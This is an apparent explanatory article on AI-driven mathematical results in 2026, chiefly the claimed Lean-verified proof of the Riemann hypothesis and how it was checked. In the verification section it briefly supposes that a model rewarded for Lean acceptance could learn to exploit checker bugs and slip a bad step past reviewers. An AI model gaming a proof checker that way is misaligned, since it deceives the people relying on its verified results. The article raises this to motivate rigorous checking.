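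Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better. For any fixed δ above 0, the number of pairs would stay below n^(1 + δ) once n was large enough. On 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved this by finding arrangements with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs for some fixed δ above 0 and infinitely many n. The Princeton mathematician Will Sawin soon showed that δ can be 0.014. The factor n^0.014 is only about 25 even with 10¹⁰⁰ points, but it eventually exceeds the factor a grid gives.

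The grid corresponds to the Gaussian integers, the numbers a + bi where a and b are integers. Among these, 5 factors as (2 + i)(2 − i) and 13 as (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i). Replacing a factor with its mirror image gives a number of the same size that points in a different direction, which is why 65 has 16 directions. To get more directions, Erdős had to use larger and larger primes, which required a larger grid.

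OpenAI's model kept the primes fixed and changed the number system. In systems of higher degree, which have more independent components than the two of a + bi, one prime can split into many pairs of factors, and each pair multiplies the number of directions. The numbers in such a system form a lattice in a space of many dimensions. The construction takes the lattice points in a bounded region and projects them onto a plane. If f is half the degree, there are about Aᶠ points, each with about Bᶠ partners, where A and B are fixed numbers above 1. This gives about

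n^(1 + log B / log A)

pairs, and the extra exponent does not shrink as f grows. The method requires an endless supply of number systems that stay well behaved as their degree rises. A theorem of Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich from the 1960s provides them.

People contributed little to the discovery. OpenAI was testing a general-purpose model on a collection of Erdős problems, and the model wrote this proof in a single attempt. Staff then improved the writing with Codex, the company's coding tool, and outside mathematicians checked the argument. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler version that takes only a few pages. Erdős had offered $500 for a proof or disproof.

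Sawin explains in the *Remarks* why the idea was easy to miss. The natural way to generalize the grid is to choose one larger number system and take more and more of its points. That gives the same bound as Erdős's grid whichever system you choose, so nothing suggests that a sequence of systems would help. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly looked for a counterexample and thought of raising the degree, but such arguments are hard to control and often fail.

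### Two conjectures in July

A graph is a set of points with lines connecting some of them, and a cycle is a route along the lines that returns to its start without visiting any other point twice. A bridge is a line whose removal would cut off one part of the graph from another, so no cycle can include it. The cycle double cover conjecture states that every graph without a bridge has a collection of cycles that uses each line exactly twice. For example, four points that are all connected to one another have six lines between them, and the four triangles use each line twice. If you can draw a bridgeless graph on a plane without crossings, the outlines of the regions use each line twice, because each line has a region on either side. The conjecture is difficult to prove for graphs that you cannot draw this way.

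On 10 July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, a publicly available model, proved the conjecture, which was about 50 years old. According to Alberto (2026), who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, the prompt told the model to spend at least eight hours on the problem before giving up, but it produced a proof after one hour.

Ten days later, Levent Alpöge announced that Anthropic's Claude Fable, working alone, had disproved the 87-year-old Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture concerns maps that move each point to a new position given by polynomials in its coordinates. The Jacobian of such a map measures how much it stretches or shrinks a small region around each point. According to the conjecture, if the Jacobian is the same nonzero number everywhere, then other polynomials reverse the map. A counterexample consists of explicit formulas, so it is far easier to check than to find. Terence Tao,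 a Fields medalist who studied Claude's counterexample, thought Claude was very unlikely to have found it by brute force.

### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe the motion of fluids. One of the Clay Institute's million-dollar problems asks whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth or can reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI announced a solution on 8 September 2026, with a full formalization in Lean.

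OpenAI had human competition. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reports that hours before the announcement, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster posted progress he had made with Alpöge. Their work built on a research program started by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Buckmaster and Alpöge had Lean proofs of the three results they made public. They held back a fourth, about blowup in a version of the equations with weaker friction, because Lean had not finished checking it.

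The computer scientist Lance Fortnow, who wrote the post, observed that both teams were using Lean to put a date on their claims before they had a readable account of the mathematics. Alpöge did the same with the Riemann hypothesis two months later.

One reader of the blog argued that people had already solved similar, simpler problems, and that OpenAI chose Navier–Stokes because it had heard that they were close to a solution. On this view, the hardest part of research is knowing which approach to explore, and mathematicians had already done that. The reader gave no evidence about OpenAI's motives, but the mathematicians' earlier work is documented. The unit distance result is therefore a better example of a model finding its own approach, although Navier–Stokes is the more famous problem.

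### OpenAI's October release

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 problems, many of which have more than one paper. For example, Fortnow (2026), in *OpenAI Math Collection*, lists 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science, with 73 papers in total.

OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so the release covers roughly 9 percent of them. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claimed full solutions for 63 percent of the 372 problems in the release and solutions of special cases for another 27 percent. That is about 234 claimed full solutions, or 6 percent of the problems attempted.

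Most of the results took a single prompt, and OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average computation at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive public service. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that this costs $100 to $1,000 per result. All 372 would then have cost between $37,000 and $372,000, not counting failed attempts. OpenAI published the prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results, so outsiders cannot check how much guidance the others involved.

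OpenAI withdrew three of the papers the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that one paper had a sign error and the other two depended on it. Another 14 proofs had needed repairs by 10 October, which is normal for new research. Three withdrawals out of 722 is a very low rate, mainly because people had read so few of the papers.

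None of the withdrawn papers had Lean code. Leech and colleagues reported that 42 percent of the full set had a complete Lean proof, while Kevin Buzzard, writing on Xena a month later, found that about 45 percent had some Lean code. Buzzard counted 290 theorems with Lean code, but in about 38 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper, for example, claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra from 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. That leaves about 250 theorems whose code at least states the main result. The evidence for the rest of the release is a model's prose and whatever checking experts have done since.

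### The Unique Games Conjecture

The Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, is among the results with a Lean proof. A unique game has a large set of unknowns, each with one of k possible values, and a list of rules about pairs of them. In each rule, the value of one unknown determines the value of the other. If it's possible to satisfy every rule, you can easily find a solution by trying each value for one unknown, working out the values that follow from it, and stopping when nothing conflicts.

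The conjecture is about games in which a few rules must fail. It states that, unless P = NP, for any small ε there is a k for which no efficient method can reliably distinguish games where a share 1 − ε of the rules can be satisfied from games where at most a share ε can. (P = NP would mean that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve, which most experts doubt.) With ε at 1 percent, no efficient method could reliably distinguish a game where 99 percent of the rules can be satisfied from one where at most 1 percent can.

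This difficulty carries over to many practical problems. One is to divide the points of a graph into two groups so that as many lines as possible run between the groups. A method from the 1990s always gets at least 87.8 percent of the maximum. If the conjecture is true, no efficient method can guarantee a higher percentage unless P = NP. Under the same conditions, no efficient method can improve on the guarantee given by a standard technique called semidefinite programming for a large family of optimization problems.

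Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, quotes his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked toward a proof of the conjecture for as long as he had known her. Proofs in this area use codes, which are ways of writing a value with so much redundancy that a few random checks reveal an inconsistency. Researchers had long relied on the long code and a more compact version, the short code. Moshkovitz said the model had invented a third code, with a recursive construction she found bizarre. She also complained that the paper was almost impossible to read without AI help. The release includes separate proofs of the conjecture's main consequences that do not rely on the conjecture itself.

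### Whether AI only solves problems that suit it

Tim Gowers heard about the unit distance result on a video call and thought the model had proved the conjecture. He spent the evening wondering whether mathematicians would soon be finished. The next morning he learned that the model had disproved it, which he calls "a big relief" in the essays by Alon and colleagues. He could imagine a machine finding a counterexample by trying many things until it got lucky, but a proof would probably have required a major new idea.

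His relief reflects a common objection, that AI solves problems that happen to suit it. In January 2026 the mathematician Daniel Litt told Epoch AI, a research group, that models did better where they could write code, for instance to look for a counterexample to an inequality. He considered them much weaker in algebraic geometry and number theory. In August, after the unit distance result, Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) still maintained that AI models were nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians. That month Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) still described AI's greatest mathematical successes as answers to Erdős's questions.

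Gowers suggests a way to make the objection precise. Suppose that an expert could reconstruct a proof from k yes-or-no hints in time t. Without any hints, the expert could try all 2ᵏ possible sequences of answers, so the difficulty of the proof is roughly

2ᵏ + t

Ten hints would mean 1,024 sequences, and thirty would mean about a billion. Gowers thinks the unit distance problem would need only a few hints, including to look for a counterexample, generalize the known construction, and try number systems of increasing degree. He suspects that Larry Guth and Nets Katz's solution of a related Erdős problem, on the number of different distances between points, would have needed many more. AI would then have an advantage on problems that can be solved with a few hints that people overlook, because it can draw on the literature of every field and has time to try ideas that seem unlikely to work.

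Thomas Bloom, another contributor to the same essays, writes that disproving the conjecture would have taken a good mathematician who spent serious time on the problem, tried to refute what Erdős believed, persisted with other number systems, and knew the theory behind them. Melanie Matchett Wood thinks that a group of experts with the right backgrounds would have found the counterexample had they looked, but nobody had a reason to assemble such a group until the model had succeeded. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) reports that a second system, made up of agents running on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro without internet access, arrived at the same main idea after 15 rounds of exploration. This offers some support for the view that the problem was within easy reach.

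In October, Leech and colleagues counted 78 counterexamples among the 372 results, or 21 percent. If the objection were right in general, most of the results would be counterexamples. That was roughly the pattern in July, when AI models disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a 30-year-old conjecture about network flows and the 153-year-old Maxwell conjecture, though the cycle double cover conjecture was an exception. The table gives further examples from Aaronson, Fortnow and Alberto, sorted by kind.

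| Problem | What AI models found (2026) | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Sofic groups | A group that finite permutations cannot approximate (August) | Counterexample |
| Borsuk's conjecture | A nine-dimensional set that one cannot cut into ten pieces of smaller diameter (October) | Counterexample |
| Matrix multiplication | A way to multiply two n-by-n tables of numbers in about n^(9/4) steps (October) | Construction |
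| Integer multiplication | A way to multiply two n-digit numbers in slightly fewer than n log n steps (October) | Construction |
| L = BPL | Random choices add no power to programs with very little memory (October) | General proof |
| Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions | No program can tell, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions (October) | General proof, heavy in theory |

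A result's type, such as counterexample or construction, does not reliably indicate how much theory its proof needs. The unit distance result is a counterexample, but it depends on deep number theory, and trial and error with points on a plane would not have found it. The matrix multiplication result is a construction, and Aaronson notes that it uses a completely different approach from the previous record of about n^2.37.

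Hilbert's tenth problem is the clearest case of a theory-heavy proof. Mathematicians had known since 1970 that no program can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. They had tried and failed to extend this result to fractions by finding an equation that picks out the whole numbers among them. The model's 62-page proof avoids that step and relies instead on two other new papers in the release, both in the kind of number theory that Litt had considered a weakness nine months earlier. Nobody had confirmed those two papers when Leech and colleagues wrote, so the Unique Games proof, which Lean has checked, is stronger evidence. The Unique Games proof also uses a new code that is hard to describe as a short hint that people overlooked.

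These problems were not neglected either. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) announced ten results on 1 August, including the group in the table. Zvi writes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that finding all ten would have cost about $2,000 at public prices. People then wrote the papers with the model's help. One result was on quantum parallel repetition, which Henry Yuen had worked on for a couple of years in graduate school. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* (2026), Yuen writes that he also cared deeply about several of the other problems.

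The claim that AI could only find counterexamples was wrong by October. A weaker version of the objection still holds because, as Litt points out, AI systems got their best results by working through long lists of problems and solving some of them. OpenAI's model made no reported progress on about 91 percent of its list. Mathematicians also choose problems that suit them, but they cannot try 4,000 at once.

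That advantage disappears for RH, because the bettors had named the problem decades in advance. A model that solves one problem in eleven may never solve a particular one, and the most famous problems are presumably harder than the average on the list. In August, Noam Brown of OpenAI said that the company had tried other major problems without success, apparently including some of the Clay Institute's. Anthropic published an attempt by Claude at RH the same month, which also fell short of a proof.

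## How the 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis works

The long part of the proof shows that a certain weighted sum over the primes never rises far above its expected value. The short part uses century-old methods to deduce from this that every nontrivial zero of the zeta function lies on the critical line. The long part is modeled on Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a counterpart of the Riemann hypothesis for curves, which is simple enough to illustrate with an example.

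### Stepanov's method on a small curve

The curve y² = x³ + 1 has 11 points modulo 7, meaning 11 pairs of x and y from 0 to 6 for which both sides leave the same remainder on division by 7. If x is 0, the right-hand side leaves remainder 1, so y can be 1 or 6, which gives 2 points. If x is 1, 2 or 4, the remainder is 2, so y can be 3 or 4, which gives 6 points. If x is 3, 5 or 6, the remainder is 0, so y must be 0, which gives 3 points.

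In the 1930s Helmut Hasse proved that for a cubic of this kind without repeated roots, the number of points modulo a prime p differs from p by at most 2√p. Weil proved a similar bound for all curves in the 1940s. These theorems are a form of the Riemann hypothesis, because each curve has a zeta function of its own. For this curve the zeros are the solutions of

1 + 4/7ˢ + 7/49ˢ = 0

where the 4 is the number of points minus 7. Solving the quadratic gives 1/7ˢ = (−2 ± i√3)/7. Both values have absolute value 1/√7, so every zero has real part 1/2. If the curve had more than 7 + 2√7 points, the quadratic would have two real solutions of different sizes, and the zeros would be off the line.

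Stepanov bounded the number of points with an auxiliary polynomial. Write f for x³ + 1 and f′ for its derivative, 3x², and let

R(x) = 2f(1 − f³) + f′ × (x⁷ − x)

Modulo 7, f³ equals 1 wherever f is a nonzero square, and x⁷ − x is 0 for every x. So R is 0 at every x that has two points on the curve. At these x, the first part of R has derivative 2f′ − 8f³f′ = −6f′, which is f′ modulo 7, and the second part has derivative −f′, so the derivative of R is also 0. Because R and its derivative are both 0 at each of these x, R has at least a double zero there. Where f is 0, the curve has only one point and R has at least a simple zero.

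The number of points is therefore at most the number of zeros of R, counting double zeros twice, and this is at most the degree of R, which is 12. Here one can check the result directly, because modulo 7

R(x) = −2x³(x³ − 1)²(x³ + 1)

There are double zeros at 1, 2 and 4, simple zeros at 3, 5 and 6, and a triple zero at 0. The zero at 0 is one order higher than the argument needs, which accounts for the difference between 12 and the actual count of 11.

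For a larger prime p, the same construction gives a bound of about 1.5p. This is better than the obvious bound of 2p, but far from Hasse's. To get closer, Stepanov used polynomials with zeros of a higher order M, where the first M − 1 derivatives also vanish. The bound then has the form

p + a × p/M + b × M

where a and b don't depend on p. Raising M shrinks the first error term and enlarges the second. The best choice is M close to √p, which makes both errors about √p. A similar polynomial limits the number of x for which f is not a square, and this gives a lower bound on the number of points as well.

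### Whole numbers have no derivative

To transfer the method to whole numbers, one can replace "zero at x" with "divisible by the prime p", and the degree of a polynomial with the logarithm of a number. A nonzero polynomial cannot have more zeros than its degree, and a positive whole number cannot be smaller than the product of the primes that divide it. This alone gives useful bounds. For example, the number of ways to choose 10 objects from 20 is

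20! / (10! × 10!) = 184,756 = 4 × 11 × 13 × 17 × 19

Every prime between 10 and 20 divides the number of ways to choose 10 objects from 20, because such a prime divides 20! but not 10!. The number of ways to choose n objects from 2n is less than 4ⁿ, so the logarithms of the primes between n and 2n add up to less than n log 4, or about 1.39n. The true sum is close to n. Pafnuty Chebyshev found tighter limits around 1850 using a more elaborate combination of factorials.

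Each of these primes divides 184,756 only once, so it corresponds to a simple zero. A counterpart of Stepanov's method would need a number that the primes divide many times and whose size grows no faster than necessary. Raising 184,756 to the power M does not help, because although each prime then divides the result M times, the logarithm also becomes M times as large.

Stepanov could construct zeros of high order because polynomials have derivatives, but whole numbers have no useful equivalent. If a derivative of whole numbers obeyed the usual product rule, then 1 = 1 × 1 would give 1′ = 1′ + 1′, so 1′ would be 0. Since 2 = 1 + 1, the sum rule would make 2′ equal 0 too, and so on for every whole number. Alpöge and Claude therefore needed another way to make primes divide something repeatedly.

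### The weighted prime sum

The inequality at the center of the proof concerns the sum

Σ Λ(n) × (X/n − 1), over all n up to X

Here Λ(n) is log p if n is a power of a prime p, and 0 otherwise. The weight X/n − 1 is large for small n and falls to 0 at n = X. The sum's expected value is X log X − (1 + γ)X, where γ is about 0.577. At X = 10, the only nonzero terms are those for n = 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9. They add up to 9.114, and the expected value is 7.254.

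Let G(X) be the sum minus its expected value, so that G(10) is 1.861. To see how the zeros determine G(X), one writes the sum as an integral of

−ζ′(s)/ζ(s) × Xˢ / (s(s − 1))

along a vertical line in the complex plane with real part above 1. Moving the line to the left changes the integral only when it crosses a point where this expression becomes infinite. Each such point contributes a definite amount, its residue:

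| Point | Contribution to the sum |
|---|---|
| s = 1 | X log X − (1 + γ)X |
| s = 0 | log 2π, about 1.838 |
| Each nontrivial zero ρ | −X^ρ / (ρ(ρ − 1)) |
| Trivial zeros | Almost nothing |

The first row is the expected value, so G(X) consists of the constant 1.838 and one wave for each nontrivial zero. If RH holds, all the waves together cannot exceed (2 + γ − log 4π) × √X, or about 0.046√X. At X = 10 this bound is 0.15, and the actual remainder is 0.02. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online guide to the Lean code, includes a graph of this remainder for X up to ten million.

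### Why an upper bound is enough

Suppose that for every ε above 0, however small, there is a constant C such that

G(X) ≤ C × X^(1/2 + ε)

for all large X. This condition puts no limit on how far G(X) can fall below 0, yet it implies RH. Intuitively, a zero off the line adds a wave that grows faster than the bound allows, with crests as high as its troughs are deep, so a ceiling should be enough to exclude it. One still has to rule out that other waves always cancel the crests, and a theorem of Edmund Landau from 1905 does this.

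Let h(X) be the bound minus G(X), so that h(X) is never negative once X is large. The integral of h(X)/X^(s + 1) from 1 to infinity converges when the real part of s is above 1, where it equals an expression containing ζ′(s)/ζ(s). Landau proved that if h is never negative from some point on, the integral keeps converging as s moves left until the expression has a singularity on the real axis. The expression has no singularity at s = 1, because G(X) already has the expected value subtracted, and the zeta function has no zeros on the real axis between 0 and 1. The first singularity is therefore the one the bound produces at 1/2 + ε.

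So the integral converges, and the expression is finite, wherever the real part of s is above 1/2 + ε. But ζ′(s)/ζ(s) is infinite at a zero of the zeta function, so this region contains no zeros. Since ε can be as small as one likes, no zero has real part above 1/2. A nontrivial zero with real part below 1/2 would have a mirror image with real part above 1/2, so every nontrivial zero is on the critical line.

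Landau's theorem has many uses of this kind. *The centre of mass of the primes* (2026) uses it to show that RH is equivalent to another one-sided statement, about the difference between π(t) and the logarithmic integral starting from 2. If one divides this difference by t and integrates from 2 to x, the result is negative for all large x exactly when RH is true. Littlewood proved that the difference itself changes sign infinitely often, but the integral smooths out those changes.

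### The inequality in the actual proof

In a guide to the proof for the zeta function, Rubinstein labels the main inequality (M) and describes it as an upper bound for a weighted sum over prime powers. That matches the condition above, but he also needs two estimates for Dirichlet characters to deduce RH. The reason becomes clear from the formula that Liu (2026), in *On a complete written proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, uses. For RH alone, and apart from a factor of x, the sum is

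Σ Λ(n) × (1 − χ(n)) × (x/n − 1), over all n up to x

where χ is a Dirichlet character that depends on a chosen prime d and takes only the values 1, −1 and 0. Primes with χ(p) = −1 count double and primes with χ(p) = 1 drop out. This leaves the expected total about the same, but the zeros of the L-function of χ now add waves too, with the opposite sign. If one of these zeros coincided with a zero of the zeta function, the two waves could cancel, and the inequality would fail to detect a zero off the line.

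Liu avoids this by supposing that a zero lies off the line and then choosing d so that the new L-function has no zeros nearby. Liu lets x grow and applies Landau's argument only after fixing d. Rubinstein's two estimates presumably serve the same purpose, since he proves them for suitably chosen auxiliary primes. To get GRH as well, Liu restricts n to numbers that leave remainder 1 when divided by a fixed number, which brings in the zeros of other Dirichlet L-functions.

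The original release has a somewhat weaker inequality. According to *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, the bound is x^(1/2 + 9ε) and holds for all x in certain windows from Y to Y^(3/2), with arbitrarily large Y. These windows are enough because each wave oscillates at a steady rate in log x, and the windows get longer on that scale. A wave with the frequency of the lowest zero completes about ten oscillations between 10⁴ and 10⁶, and more in later windows. Two kernels have checked the step from the windows to RH separately from the rest of the proof.

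### Theta lifts

The remaining step is to prove the inequality, and it requires primes to divide something many times. This step uses the theta function, whose symmetry Loeffler and Stoll used to derive the equation for ζ in Mathlib. Number theorists call functions with an infinite group of such symmetries automorphic forms.

Primes enter through the derivatives of theta functions. In the number system of the Gaussian integers, some primes factor, as 5 does, and others, such as 3, 7 and 11, stay prime. Number theorists call the second kind inert. For a suitable theta function belonging to such a system, the derivative of order a at 0, divided by the right constant, is an algebraic number that each inert prime p divides about

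a/p + a/p³ + a/p⁵ + …

times. A factorial behaves in a similar way. The prime 7 divides 100! sixteen times, because up to 100 there are fourteen multiples of 7, two of which are multiples of 49. For a factorial, however, every prime and every power counts, while here only odd powers of inert primes do. Those are exactly the powers that the factor 1 − χ(n) picks out. If one takes log p for each time p divides the derivative and adds everything up, the result is a weighted prime sum.

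By itself this is a more elaborate version of the argument with 184,756. To multiply the effect, the proof passes automorphic forms through a series of unitary groups. These groups preserve lengths in a space with complex coordinates, as rotations do in ordinary space, though here some squared lengths may be negative. Some theta functions have two variables, x and y, and are automorphic in each for a different group. Multiplying such a theta function by an automorphic form F(x) for the first group and integrating over x gives a function of y that is an automorphic form for the second group. This operation, called a theta lift, is like multiplying a list of numbers by a table to get a new list with a different length.

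Since the result is again an automorphic form, one can lift it to a third group, then a fourth. Each lift adds another round of divisibility by the same primes, so after m lifts the prime sum counts m times. This substitutes for a zero of order m. Maier (2026) notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive suggestion, which was to use a chain of lifts whose length grows like the square root of the length of the prime sum. Stepanov's best order of vanishing, √p, has the same form.

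### Trapping a determinant

Stepanov used a nonzero polynomial whose degree limited how many zeros it could have. In the proof of RH, a determinant plays that role. One takes almost a full set of independent forms from a large space of automorphic forms, sends them through the chain, and computes the determinant from the inner products of the results. It measures the volume of the box that the resulting forms span.

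There are two bounds on its size. If the primes divide the lifted forms many times, one can divide by those primes and still have forms with the right kind of whole-number coefficients. The more primes there are, the smaller the forms become, which gives an upper bound. But the determinant is not 0, and after one clears its denominators it behaves like a whole number, which cannot be closer to 0 than 1 is. This gives a lower bound. In a simplified form of Liu's notation, where log V is the logarithm of the determinant divided by the dimension of the space,

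A − E ≤ log V ≤ A − m × R + E

R is the excess of the prime sum over its expected value, divided by x. A is a large quantity that appears on both sides and cancels, and E covers the errors. It follows that

R ≤ 2E/m

Measured on the same scale as R, E grows more slowly than any positive power of x. The chain length m is the smallest power of 2 at least as large as √x. The bound on R is therefore slightly more than 1/√x, and multiplying it by x gives slightly more than √x, as Landau's argument requires. Liu's exact exponent is 1/2 + 6ε.

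A much longer chain with errors this small would give a bound well below √x. That bound would be false, because the zeros on the critical line already produce waves of height √x.

The bound gives only an upper limit on the number of primes, because too few primes would make the determinant larger. The example with 184,756 has the same limitation, because knowing that certain primes divide a number limits how many of them there can be but doesn't show that there are any. The proof needed Landau's theorem to show that a one-sided bound is enough.

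These determinants are far too large to compute. For x equal to one million, Liu's recipe would give a chain of 1,024 lifts, starting from a unitary group acting on a space with about 10³⁰ dimensions. The inequality holds only for sufficiently large x, and a million may not be large enough.

Liu's written proof is about 700 pages long, and the number of pages in each part gives some idea of where the difficulty lies:

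| Part | Pages | Content |
|---|---|---|
| I | 48 | Choice of the primes, number systems and spaces |
| II | 126 | Proof that the chosen forms fill almost the whole space |
| III | 98 | Theta lifts and the upper bound |
| IV | 99 | Tools for controlling denominators |
| V | 229 | The lower bound |
| VI | 7 | Deduction of GRH |
| Appendices | 62 | Calculations at individual primes |

The lower bound takes the most work because a small determinant could have a large denominator. To control the denominators, Liu takes one prime at a time and compares the determinant with that of a slightly altered chain, whose denominators are easier to handle. The ratio involves special values of L-functions. To bound it, Liu uses Selmer groups, which number theorists normally use to limit the rational solutions of equations. By contrast, Part VI covers all the upper bounds described above in only seven pages.

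### From 6 October to 16 November

Alpöge's announcement includes a rough timeline that Claude compiled. Alpöge warned that he was paraphrasing some entries without fully understanding them and might have to correct them.

In the first entry, for 6 October, a determinant takes the place of Stepanov's polynomial. From then on, Alpöge and Claude also used a determinant to prove that a certain quantity is never negative, and interpreted this as Stepanov's argument with zeros of order one. On 9 October they had the result about inert primes and the derivatives of theta functions. Around 19 October they were working with a new proof of Weil's theorem and Pierre Deligne's generalization of it, which relies mainly on the sign of a sum. A day later they settled on the prime sum with weights X/n − 1.

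They still had no counterpart of higher-order zeros. They later found a determinant of automorphic forms that gave order two, and realized that further theta lifts would raise the order. Alpöge writes that from then on he knew they would succeed, although he had little experience with automorphic forms on large groups. The timeline ends on 16 November, four days before the release.

These steps are hard to match to the code. Maier reports that the archive contains around 819,000 theorems and lemmas and no comments. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the archive's files, marks where each step of the timeline seems to be and rates the evidence as clear, plausible or weak. The map also uses an automatic classifier to assign each file to a field of mathematics, but its labels match a language model's only about half the time.

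### How much people can explain

On 21 November, the day after the release, Rubinstein posted a 164-page guide, which he expanded to 265 pages the next day. He wrote it with Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini. The guide deduces RH from (M) and proves the two estimates for Dirichlet characters from published theorems. It also works through the simplest case, that of the lemniscate, a figure-eight curve connected with the number system a + bi.

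In the guide, Rubinstein reduces (M) to thirteen numbered hypotheses in the language of classical number theory and indicates which ingredients he takes from the Lean code. He proves none of the hypotheses outright, so the guide does not prove (M). Lean has checked the theorem itself, so these gaps affect only the explanation, though a hypothesis could still be false if the guide misstates it. At that point, people understood the argument only as far as (M). Maier wrote at the time that nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the whole argument.

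Luke Sernau and his colleagues then made the code much easier to study by rewriting it. Their proof of 25 November has a readable edition of about 300,000 lines as well as the compact edition of about 76,000. The compact edition has 794 files, compared with 175,187 in the original.

Rubinstein reported the next day that the compact edition had passed all his checks. Every file compiled, and the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. A program called Comparator also confirmed that the statements were the intended ones and ran the proof through six kernels in five hours. Rubinstein could not use Comparator's sandbox, which isolates the code from the rest of the machine, on his computers, but Andrew Sutherland of MIT got the same result with the sandbox on.

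Liu followed Sernau's arrangement at the end of November but relied only on published mathematics, not on the Lean code, so specialists can now read a complete proof of GRH in ordinary mathematical prose. Liu used both Codex and Claude for drafting, reasoning and checking, and thanks a reader for finding an error. Few people can have read all 700 pages yet, so it is too early to say how reliable the text is. If it has a mistake, the theorem will still be true, but part of the explanation will need repair.

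The method already applies beyond Dirichlet L-functions. On 29 November, Liu and the AI company AxiomMath independently released proofs for the zeta functions of two large families of number systems, the totally real and CM fields. Both proofs use determinants of theta lifts, but they cover the two families in different ways. These results are probably part of the wider hypothesis that Masullo hopes to prove.

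Other mathematicians are working on shorter explanations. The number theorist Jack Thorne lectured on the proof in Cambridge on 1 December to an audience of hundreds, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. A day later, Holtz (2026), in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, showed that one needs even less information about the primes than Landau's argument assumes, just a bound on an average of the prime sum at the fourth powers 1, 16, 81, 256 and so on. She also restates the remaining arithmetic estimate in terms of a single space, but she does not prove its key bound. A short proof of the whole hypothesis therefore still depends on an easier way to do what takes Liu hundreds of pages.

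## How 17 million lines of proof were checked

When the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof of RH on 21 November 2026, nobody had written it out in full in prose, and no one could have read 17 million lines of code in a day. They left the proof to programs and needed people only for the statement. On 12 November, eight days before the release, Kevin Buzzard had published on Xena four questions to ask about any theorem that comes with Lean code. The Lean and Mathlib communities answered them one by one in their certificate:

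1. Does the formal statement say what the theorem is supposed to say?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement, and not just a similar one?
4. Is the proof valid, or did it get through because of a bug in the checker?

Buzzard was thinking mainly of code written by AI models. Lean's official manual, the Lean Language Reference, distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are written to mislead the reader or exploit a bug. It classes any unreviewed AI-generated proof as malicious and recommends the strictest checks for it. This makes sense even if nobody suspects Claude of cheating. A model rewarded whenever Lean accepts a proof could learn to exploit a bug in Lean, and a reader would be unlikely to find the bad step among 17 million lines.

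### Reading the statement

Only people can answer the first question, because a kernel can't check whether a definition matches its intended meaning. For RH, they had answered it before the release. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, which describes Mathlib's definition, appeared in July 2025, 16 months earlier, so nobody could have written the definition to suit Claude's proof.

Artificial Wasteland's web page *The Twenty Lines* tests the statements in the release by removing one condition at a time and proving in Lean what changes. For example, Mathlib's version of RH is false without the condition that s is not a negative even integer, because ζ(−2) = 0.

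The statements about GRH had no such history, because Alpöge and Claude wrote them for the release. The communities' certificate mentions only RH, so anyone who wants to rely on the result for GRH should read these statements or find someone who has. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* explains that two small files contain all the release's claims and the other 175,185 contain only their proof. The part to read, including Mathlib's definition of RH, is about twenty lines long.

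The main statement for GRH covers every Dirichlet character and, like the usual form of the hypothesis, concerns only zeros with real part strictly between 0 and 1. In Lean, this condition begins with `0 < s.re`. Replacing `<` with `≤` here would make the statement false.

Take the character with period 2, which is 1 at every odd number and 0 at every even one. Its L-function is the sum of 1/nˢ over the odd numbers, which equals

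(1 − 1/2ˢ) × ζ(s)

The first factor is zero whenever 2ˢ = 1, which happens at every whole-number multiple of 2πi/log 2 (about 9.06i), including s = 0. There are infinitely many of these zeros, all with real part 0. They have nothing to do with the primes' irregularities, and GRH does not cover them.

The release has a separate statement for primitive characters, which are those that can't be made from a character with a shorter period by setting more of its values to 0. (The character above is not primitive, because it comes from the one that is always 1.) The L-functions of primitive characters have no such column, but some are still zero at s = 0, so the strict inequality is necessary here too. An example is the L-function of the character with period 5 whose values at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 are 1, −1, −1, 1 and 0.

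Another of the statements is that no Dirichlet L-function has a zero with real part above 1/2. It excludes s = 1 when the character takes only the values 0 and 1, because the L-function then goes to infinity at 1, as ζ does, and Lean has only a placeholder value there.

A reader of these lines still has to trust Mathlib's definitions of complex numbers, characters and L-functions. Sernau's shorter proof uses a later version of Mathlib than the original release, and some lower-level definitions have changed. Artificial Wasteland quotes Sutherland as saying that nobody has formally checked that the statements are equivalent in the two versions. It would be surprising if they weren't, because Mathlib's developers were tidying the library without changing what a complex number is, and the page's own tests gave the same results in both.

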